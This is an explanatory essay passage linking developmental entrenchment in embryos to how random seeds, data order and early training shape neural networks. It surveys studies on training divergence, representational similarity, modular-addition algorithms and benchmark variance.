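The other main evidence comes from comparing whole embryos. Embryos of related animals often resemble each other most in the middle of development, at what the embryologist Klaus Sander called the phylotypic stage. In vertebrates, this is around when the organs begin to form. In 2001, Galis and Johan Metz reviewed research on birth defects and found that disturbances at this stage caused higher mortality and many different abnormalities rather than one typical set. This variety suggests that many parts interact at that point. Some biologists have denied that vertebrates have a highly conserved stage, though Wimsatt thinks the evidence for one has grown.

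### Why "early" is the wrong word

Related species often differ more in their first stages of development than in the middle ones, and then diverge again, a pattern biologists call the developmental hourglass. If early parts always had the most dependents, the first stages would vary least. Some echinoderms, the group that includes sea urchins, have even lost their larval stage with little apparent harm. The nineteenth-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer held that related embryos start out alike and then diverge, but Amundson notes in *Development and Evolution* that von Baer's laws are only approximately true.

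Gene circuits can also diverge while the organ they build stays the same. Flies and vertebrates share the heart kernel only as a set of roles and the relations between them. Their DNA sequences differ, and in some cases different genes fill the same roles. Two species of roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, form the vulva from corresponding cells but use different chemical signals to trigger it. Such cases illustrate why Love (2024), in *Evolution and Development*, treats the meaning of "conserved mechanisms" as an unsolved puzzle. They are evidence that particular genes are not entrenched, but what the genes do may still be. If later parts need only a signal at the right time and place, any gene that provides the signal will do.

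Defenders of entrenchment reply similarly to the hourglass, arguing that a step's resistance to change depends on how many other steps depend on it, not on how early it occurs. Sander and the biologist Rudolf Raff suggested that interactions across the whole embryo peak in the middle of development and become more local as separate organs form. Earlier steps may also be free to vary if later regulation corrects for the differences, a property called canalization. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that many early routes can lead to nearly the same middle stage.

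This reply works only if "dependent" parts are limited to those that a change would damage, and finding those takes experiments. If we counted everything downstream, the first cell division should be the most conserved event of all, since the whole body is downstream of it. Wimsatt and Schank also think that early stages are quite entrenched within each lineage, because interfering with them experimentally causes problems. They still have to explain how those stages came to differ between lineages.

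The revised claim could easily become impossible to refute. Wimsatt and James Griesemer have identified six ways biological parts can escape entrenchment, so someone could always explain a variable early part by appealing to one of them. Developmental geneticists also often infer from a gene's conservation that it has many dependents. That may be a reasonable guess, but it can't then serve as evidence that having many dependents causes conservation.

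In a fair test, researchers would alter many parts slightly in one species, count what goes wrong in each case, and only then measure how much those parts vary among related species. If the parts with the most dependents varied as much as the others, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The same experiments would help to distinguish entrenchment from canalization, which also keeps features stable. A canalized feature tends to return to normal after a disturbance, while a change to an entrenched one causes damage later in development.

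Showing that an entrenched part is arbitrary is harder, and requires replacing it along with the parts that depend on it. The rebuilt ancestral section of Hsp90 passed such a test in yeast, but biologists cannot yet run one on most parts of an embryo.

### When to expect entrenchment

Wimsatt argues that in almost any system with different kinds of parts, including machines and cultures, some parts will be more entrenched than others. Entrenchment makes early accidents permanent only if five conditions hold, and researchers can check each of them without any knowledge of embryology.

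1. **Later parts form in response to earlier ones.** Altering an early part before the later ones exist should change what forms.
2. **Some parts have many more dependents than others.** Damaging the parts of a finished system one at a time should reveal which ones the rest relies on.
3. **The dependents cannot easily compensate.** If a spare copy takes over, or the later parts correct the disturbance, the early part is free to change.
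4. **The dependents cannot all adjust along with the part.** A change has to be harmful at first, and the process has to reject changes that are harmful at first, even if they would eventually lead to something better.
5. **More than one version would have worked at the start.** Systems that begin independently should settle on different versions and then keep them. If they all settle on the same one, it may be stable because nothing else works.

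Neural networks may not meet the fourth condition, because one gradient descent step can adjust an early layer and all the layers that depend on it at the same time.

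## What makes two training runs diverge

Entrenchment can preserve early accidents, but it makes separate runs diverge only if their accidents differ. In evolution, these accidents come from mutation and drift. A training run has several sources of chance, and researchers have found that almost any of them, however slight, can lead to a different network.

### The sources of chance and what a seed fixes

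Besides the random initialization and data order, most training runs have two other main sources of chance:

- **Data augmentation** randomly alters the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping images, so that the network gets more variety from the same data.
- **Rounding differences** arise because parallel hardware splits long sums into pieces and may combine the pieces in a different order each time.

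The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it keeps a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three. Then 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

The order of the training data can make two runs diverge even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose one training example moves a weight halfway towards 0 and another moves it halfway towards 1. A weight that starts at 0 ends at 0.5 if the first example comes first, but at 0.25 if the order is reversed. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) explain in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* that such differences can last because a network's loss has many low points, and the order of small updates can affect which one a run reaches.

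The seed fixes the initialization, the data order and the augmentation, but not the rounding differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that switching these differences off in the software library they tested slowed its operations by about 15 percent. In one test, the differences changed a single operation's output by only 0.003 percent, but unless engineers switch them off, two runs with the same seed can still produce different networks.

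### Branching a run

Two runs with different seeds differ from the first step, so comparing the finished networks does not show when their outcomes became fixed. To find out, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced a branching experiment in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and augmentation. Repeating this with copies made at different steps resembles restarting the LTEE from samples frozen at different generations.

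The researchers compared the finished copies by blending their weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line from one network to the other. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along this line, they called the original network stable. A large rise means the copies ended up in separate low regions of the loss.

When the team branched at the start of training, only the smallest of their standard networks, which recognised handwritten digits, was stable. Some blends of the others did no better than random guessing, but the others all became stable fairly early. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained on a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, became stable after 3 percent of training, and ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection, after 20 percent.

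Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on two of the networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, no matter how late they had branched. The results were practically the same.

### The butterfly effect

In these experiments, the two copies kept receiving different data until the end. The results therefore combine the network's sensitivity to a small change with the effect of thousands of further changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated the two by making a single change:

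1. Train a network until step t.
2. Make two copies, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and no rounding differences.
4. Measure how different the finished networks are.

When the researchers left out the disturbance, the two copies stayed exactly identical, so any difference between them must have come from it.

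Their main measure was the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two copies and ℓ is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

The first term is the loss of a network made by blending the two networks' weights, and the other two subtract the average of their separate losses, weighted in the same proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copies have losses of 0.12 and 0.14, and that an equal blend of their weights has a loss of 1.53. At α = 0.5 the expression equals 1.53 − 0.13, or 1.40. Kwok and colleagues calculated the expression at eleven evenly spaced values of α and took the highest result.

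At the start of training, a disturbance only 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights produced a large barrier in ResNet-20. Changing a single weight by the same relative amount was also enough, though this change was well below the size of ordinary rounding noise.

This extreme sensitivity did not last long. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when the researchers applied them 0.5 percent of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through training, only a disturbance about 10 percent as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. The direction of the disturbance mattered little early on but more later. A wider, shallower network and a more gradual increase in step size at the start both made training more stable, but even together they did not eliminate the early sensitivity.

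The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences typically grow exponentially at first. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the barrier and in the distance between the weights, but found it in neither. The name therefore describes the sensitivity to small differences, but not how those differences grow.

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. If their units are in a different order, blending their weights combines unrelated units and raises the loss. To test for this, the team used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match its weights to the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink. Other researchers have used the same kind of algorithm to reduce barriers between networks with different initializations, so its failure here suggests that the copies differed by more than the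 order of their units. It isn't proof, because a better algorithm might find an ordering that this one missed. Measuring how differently such networks behave also requires other tests.

### Mixed results in language models

Fine-tuning was much less sensitive in the image classifiers, as one might expect since it starts from trained weights. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a fully pretrained ResNet-50 on a second set of photographs, disturbances of up to 1 percent produced barriers close to zero.

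The results for language models were less consistent. The team fine-tuned MultiBERT, a research version of the language model BERT, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Earlier disturbances during fine-tuning again produced larger barriers, but longer pretraining did not always lower them. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems, and again found that longer pretraining could reduce stability. They suspect that the models had become too closely fitted to their pretraining data, but did not test this.

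Sensitivity can also remain high well into pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed it at ten points. Two copies that differed only by a tiny disturbance at step 2,000 disagreed about the most likely next word (or part of a word) about 27 percent of the time after 1,000 more steps. The same disturbance at step 4,000 led to disagreement at most 1.5 percent of the time. In both cases, the two copies' average losses stayed close.

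Much of this difference probably reflects the size of the training steps, which engineers usually reduce as training goes on. Across the ten points, step size had a 0.98 correlation with how far apart the copies' updates were at the end of a shorter test, compared with only 0.64 for the score Liu and colleagues designed to detect sensitivity. But step size cannot explain the early drop that Kwok and colleagues found, because the steps were still getting larger at that point. The two studies also measured different things, and networks can disagree on many individual predictions without a loss barrier between them.

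The effect was much weaker when Liu and colleagues further trained an existing checkpoint of OLMo with 1.5 billion weights. Disturbances changed about 2.3 percent of the model's predictions. The effect could be weaker because of the model's size, its earlier training or the different training recipe, and the experiment does not separate these.

Liu and colleagues also disturbed the running averages of past gradients that the training program uses to choose its next step. In the small model, this had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. If the program multiplies the old average by β at every step, the influence of a past gradient halves every log(0.5)/log(β) steps, which is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 for β = 0.999. A replay therefore needs a checkpoint that contains these averages as well as the weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes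 a branching method that restores both, then reorders the remaining data in blocks so that the two branches have seen the same examples whenever the researchers compare them.

### Why the sources cannot be added up

Summers and Dinneen tried to measure how much of the variation between training runs comes from each source, such as initialization or data order. For each source, they trained 100 small image classifiers, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7 percent of test images when only the initialization varied, 10.6 percent when only the data order varied, and 10.5 percent with only rounding differences. When all the sources varied at once, pairs disagreed on 10.7 percent.

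The researchers then changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent. This produced roughly as much variation as any of the other sources. In one example, the altered and original networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and by 10.42 points after three. Both finished training with about 90 percent accuracy.

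Jordan (2023) later confirmed the main result in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Jordan increased one weight by 0.1 percent at initialization, kept the seed the same, and trained for 128 epochs. The altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images on average, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds.

These results make sense if each source only starts a divergence that training then amplifies. Once two runs are as different as unrelated runs, further disturbances cannot make them much more different. In Jordan's 64-epoch runs, varying only the initialization gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, and varying only the data order or only the augmentation gave about the same. Varying all three sources that Jordan controlled gave 0.160. If their effects were independent and additive,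 their variances would add, and the standard deviation would have been √3 × 0.158, or about 0.27.

The same figures show how little data order and augmentation matter on average. The total variance is the variance due to their average effect plus the variance that remains when they are fixed:

0.160² = (average effect) + 0.158².

The average effect is therefore about 0.0006, or 2.5 percent of the total, and Jordan could not distinguish it from zero with 4,000 runs. This assumes that the order and augmentation Jordan held fixed were typical. So no data order is lucky with most initializations. An order may do well with one initialization and badly with another, much as a mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations are present.

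The sources of variation remain partly distinct when training is short. When Jordan trained for only one epoch, varying a single source gave 25 to 40 percent less variation than varying all three. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on OLMo, different data changed 8.7 percent of predictions after 1,000 steps, while a single disturbance changed at most 1.9 percent. Earlier studies disagreed about whether initialization or data order matters more, possibly because some of them examined training before the effects had levelled off.

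*Signal and Noise* (2025) measured variation from initialization and variation from data order separately in language models. Both correlated strongly with how much a single run's benchmark scores fluctuated near the end of training. The same underlying instability could explain these correlations, but a benchmark with too few questions could also produce noisy scores in all three cases.

Rounding differences alone can make two long runs diverge, so repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models' patterns of refusals in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The average correlation was 0.844 between separate runs with the same seed, 0.814 between runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between copies of one run that differed only in later training.

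### Memory of the initialization's scale

Engineers choose the scale of a network's random starting weights. Doubling the scale doubles every weight but leaves the weights' signs and relative sizes unchanged. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scale still affects a network after training in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds at each. They defined initialization memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales.

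With plain gradient descent, small steps and batches of 128 images, accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. The networks still learned at least 99.5 percent of their training images at every scale. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the spread, so the networks were not simply undertrained.

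Other training recipes removed most or all of this memory. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 points. Plain gradient descent with steps ten times larger and a penalty on large weights reduced it to 0.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe with still larger steps, momentum, a weight penalty and data augmentation reduced it to 0.0 points and reached 94.2 percent accuracy.

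The penalty helps because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If its strength is λ and the step size is η, each step multiplies the existing weights by about 1 − ηλ before adding the update from the data. Over many steps, what remains of the initial weights is roughly

e^(−λ × sum of the step sizes).

The recipe that reduced the spread to 0.3 points used a λ of 0.01 and lowered the step size from 0.01 to zero over 300 epochs. With batches of 128, that is over 100,000 steps, for which the formula gives less than 1 percent. This shrinkage does not happen without the penalty.

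Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initialization and averaged over ten seeds, which removes most of the effect of the random draw. Their spread of zero therefore does not mean that different draws lead to the same network. Jordan's networks, trained with a similar recipe, had nearly the same overall accuracy but disagreed on about 5 percent of test images. Average accuracy under a standard recipe behaves like the share of red in the balancing urn, which returns to the same value from different starting points, but the images a particular network gets wrong still depend on its run.

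## How different the finished networks are

Two networks trained from different seeds have weights that look completely different, although some of that difference means nothing.

### Weights

Consider a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its own input is negative. One run might end with

3·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −2x)

and another with

5·max(0, −2x) + 3·max(0, x).

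These are the same function, but all four weights differ when the two networks are compared position by position. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 8·max(0, −0.5x), which outputs 0 at x = 1, where both originals output 3. A layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent orderings, so two runs would almost never end up with the same ordering even if they had learned the same thing. Researchers therefore mostly compare networks by what they compute.

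### Representations

Reordering also makes it hard to compare internal activity unit by unit, and one network may use several units to do what another does with one. Researchers usually compare how the networks relate inputs to each other instead. They feed the same images, say 1,000 of them, to both networks and calculate how similar each network's activity is for every pair of images. This produces two tables of the same size, even if the networks have different numbers of units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, scores how well the two tables match.

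Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores the exact similarities. For each input i, it takes the k inputs that network A represents most similarly, Nₐ(i), and the corresponding set for network B, N_b(i). The score is the average overlap:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k.

If the two networks share three of an image's ten nearest neighbours, that image scores 0.3.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. The team trained 26 varieties of small language model, with 50 seeds for most and five for the largest, which had 124 million weights. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average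 similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, because it comes from choosing the best of eight candidates.

Penalizing large weights made the heads considerably more alike across seeds, which fits the finding that such a penalty helps erase the initialization. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more consistent across seeds than the heads were. The runs therefore differed more in their individual parts than in what those parts produced together, somewhat as the LTEE populations differed more in their mutations than in their fitness.

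Networks trained from different random seeds can learn the same thing at about the same time but in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous word in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but their location in the network varied considerably.

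### The Platonic claim and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one network learned from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The evidence is more like Conway Morris's convergences than a replay experiment, because the networks differ in architecture and data as well as in seed.

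Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. If two networks with d units each produced pure random noise for n inputs, their CKA score would be roughly d/(n + d), not zero. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.5 for 1,000 units. Another reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper pair tends to have a better best match by chance.

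To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs corresponded to which and recalculated the best match each time. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. The growth in similarity measured by CKA largely disappeared, but the overlap in nearest neighbours remained. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

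Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree in much detail even on an input's nearest neighbours. The original evidence used only 1,024 captioned images, so an input's ten nearest neighbours were the closest 1 percent of the collection. An image model and a language model may both pick the only other car in the collection because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make of car. When the researchers searched 15 million examples instead, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours chosen by one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The similarity between models trained on the same kind of data changed little as the collection grew. When the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion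 to the collection, the agreement between images and text also held steady, so those models do share broad categories.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the study connected all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links, then measured how many links two models' trees shared. This overlap generally rose with model size after the correction for chance. However, the tree is partly local, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

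You and colleagues also found that convergence faded as they required the lengths of shared links to agree more closely. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts for 0.91 at their tolerant setting (τ = 1) but only 0.00007 at their moderate one (τ = 0.01). The result is good evidence against nearly exact agreement in distances, but says less about rough agreement.

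Part of this dispute is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic claim until its defenders specify this. If two representations count as the same whenever a reversible linear transformation turns one into the other, practically any two networks with at least as many units as there are test inputs will pass. If the distances between represented inputs must also be identical, models of different widths will generally fail. The evidence supports a claim between these extremes, that capable models group inputs in broadly similar ways.

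### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks that give the same answers might still calculate them differently. Researchers often test this with modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 positions and described two algorithms, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle.

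The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is the position of the answer, 1. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints either at 15° or on the opposite side, at 195°, and doubling 195° also gives 30°. All these midpoints lie in two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza. For this step, the network needs absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

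The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The closer a pair is to being opposite, the weaker the signal. For numbers a and b, the two algorithms score each candidate answer c as

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between successive numbers. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent.

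Which algorithm a network appeared to use depended mainly on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network could use learned attention, which allows multiplication, instead of a fixed average of its inputs. Networks with strong attention tended to use the Clock, while those with weak attention or more width tended to use the Pizza. This is stronger evidence for the effect of engineers' choices than for the effect of the seed. Many networks fitted neither description, and only about a third of the successful one-layer networks had the clean circles that both algorithms need.

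In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two algorithms are really different. They analysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at whole groups of units that used the same circle. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, more than 99 percent of the variation in the first layer lay on a flat, filled disc. Averaging produces such a disc, and they conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. The two networks' outputs still differed. How strongly the Pizza network favoured the right answer depended heavily on a − b, while the other network's outputs depended on it much less. Another design, which kept the two numbers' vectors separate instead of adding them, did produce a different shape.

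McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as versions of one method, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Any whole number from 0 to 90, for example, can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each group of units similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and several groups together single out one. The number of groups grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, but many different selections of circles will work. On this account, the general method is close to necessary for networks like these, but which circles a network uses is contingent.

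Networks that use the same method can still differ in efficiency. *Same features, different encodings* studied three tasks, including modular addition, and found that the efficiency of the encodings differed by up to a factor of ten depending on how the network had learned.

### Individual predictions

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of about 150,000 image models and also found that design mattered more than the starting weights. A three-dimensional map captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances between the models. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths across this map, but the initialization made little difference. Some networks had first learned random labels and so started in very different places, but their paths soon merged with the others.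 The map shows only the main trends, so two networks close together on it can still disagree about particular images.

For language models, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that two models give for the next token (a word or part of a word). If the models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

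Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)].

It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives each 0.5, it is 0.19. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of Pythia models trained from five different seeds. Similarity between the seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
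|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Context begins to matter | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Use of longer contexts improves | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models improved while becoming less alike. As an invented example, suppose two words are each correct half the time, and both models start by giving each word a probability of 0.05. Later, one model gives them 0.6 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Each model's average loss falls from 3.0 to 1.4, but the divergence between the models rises from zero to 0.9. They agreed early on only because neither yet used the context.

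The largest models, with 410 million weights, became more alike again in the fourth phase, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started. Models trained from different seeds made the most similar predictions on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions were less similar on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and least similar on rare tokens, where the finished models differed more than they had before training. The training data contain few examples of a rare token, so they do less to determine its probability.

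These models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which describes ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at each size, with two exceptions, but the answers agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, that means models trained from two different seeds give the same answer about 62 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75).

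### Average performance

Small differences in accuracy between seeds may not reflect any difference in quality. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe and different seeds. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 averaged 94.42 percent, and the best network scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

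The reason is that the networks' errors were nearly independent. About 36.2 percent of the networks classified one particular image correctly, and 60.7 percent did so for another. If these successes were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 percent. A network's test score is then like the result of 10,000 separate tosses of biased coins. If εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, the variance of the score over n images should be

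(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess comes from true differences in accuracy, which would remain even with an unlimited supply of test images. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of these true differences at 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed figure.

The same reasoning applies to language models, whose benchmarks are often small. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that the initialization or the shuffling of the data can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. For tests with two possible answers, Jordan derived that the variance in accuracy is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and a 40 percent error rate, the standard deviation is 1.4 points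 for one model and 2.0 for the difference between two. If the formula holds for such benchmarks, much of the spread Allen-Zhu describes could come from the small number of questions.

But some of the variation between runs is probably real. Allen-Zhu argues that a model trained on one-step and three-step reasoning problems but no two-step ones may learn the three-step kind late and unpredictably. Jordan's result also depends on long training. After only four epochs, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points, and runs that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other.

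### Unfamiliar inputs

Jordan's argument holds for test images of the same kind as the training images. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

In the best-known case, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on examples like those in training. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent.

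All the runs began with the same pretrained weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the random weights of the final classifying layer and in the random batches of data. Some of the models used grammar, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences contained the same words. Later researchers found that the two groups also lay in separate regions of low loss.

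Both strategies work on most of the training examples, so training does little to favour one over the other. Training can keep correcting a run's errors on familiar examples, but it does much less to correct behaviour on kinds of examples that are rare in the training data. Similarly, the LTEE bacteria differed far more on maltose than on the glucose they had evolved on.

### Whether size removes the differences

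In theory, larger models should agree more, because two models that both predicted the training text perfectly would have to give identical probabilities for it, and larger models come closer to perfect prediction. The late reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found is consistent with this. Their result may understate the trend, because their five seeds at the largest size included one of the two exceptional PolyPythias runs.

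But larger networks are not always more stable. Those two runs were both among the ten with 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning can also be less stable in a larger model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated the true standard deviation in accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller one and 2.08 for the larger. Other researchers have suggested that raising the step size gradually and training for longer with smaller steps can reduce this instability, so the training settings may matter more than the model's size.

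Evidence from much larger models is thin. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion weights each, trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but its creators have not released the checkpoints, so outsiders cannot compare the networks internally. The 2026 studies of the Platonic claim compare different models, not repeated training runs of the same model. Koepke and colleagues found that the reported rise in similarity to image models levels off for recent, stronger language models. Even a continued rise would be hard to interpret, because researchers attribute such similarity partly to overlap in training data and objectives. Models may therefore resemble each other because of what they share from training, much as related species resemble each other because of common ancestry.

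## What early training fixes in a network

Separate training runs usually end with similar accuracy and somewhat different internal structure. Those differences would matter more if early structure limited what a network could learn afterwards, as Wimsatt argues that early-built parts do in embryos. Researchers have found many lasting effects of early training, but such an effect can have at least three causes:

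- **Dependence on early structure.** Later features build on earlier ones, so what a network learns first affects what it learns next.
- **Loss of plasticity.** The network has become less able to learn anything new, for example because many of its units no longer respond to any input.
- **An unsuitable learning rate.** The learning rate is the step size η in gradient descent, and engineers usually lower it during training. A network that gets good data late may be able to learn from them, but only with larger steps than it is taking.

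Only dependence on early structure resembles generative entrenchment.

### Blurred images

Covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently damages vision in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar critical period in image classifiers. They first trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, made by shrinking each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. Then they switched to the clear images for 160 epochs, as many as a normal network received in total.

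If the images stayed blurred for longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network was much less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as a normal one. The researchers also blurred the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different times. This did the most harm around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none much later.

Other kinds of bad data did less damage. Networks recovered from early training on upside-down images or swapped class labels. Even replacing the images with random noise was less harmful than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but blurred images lead it to learn wrongly that photographs have no fine detail.

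"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks" estimated how strongly a network's output depended on the weights in each layer. In a normal network, the middle layers mattered most. In one trained on blurred images until epoch 100, the last layers mattered more, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the images became clear. This looks like entrenchment, but it could also happen if the later training steps were too small to reorganize the network.

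### Competition between pathways

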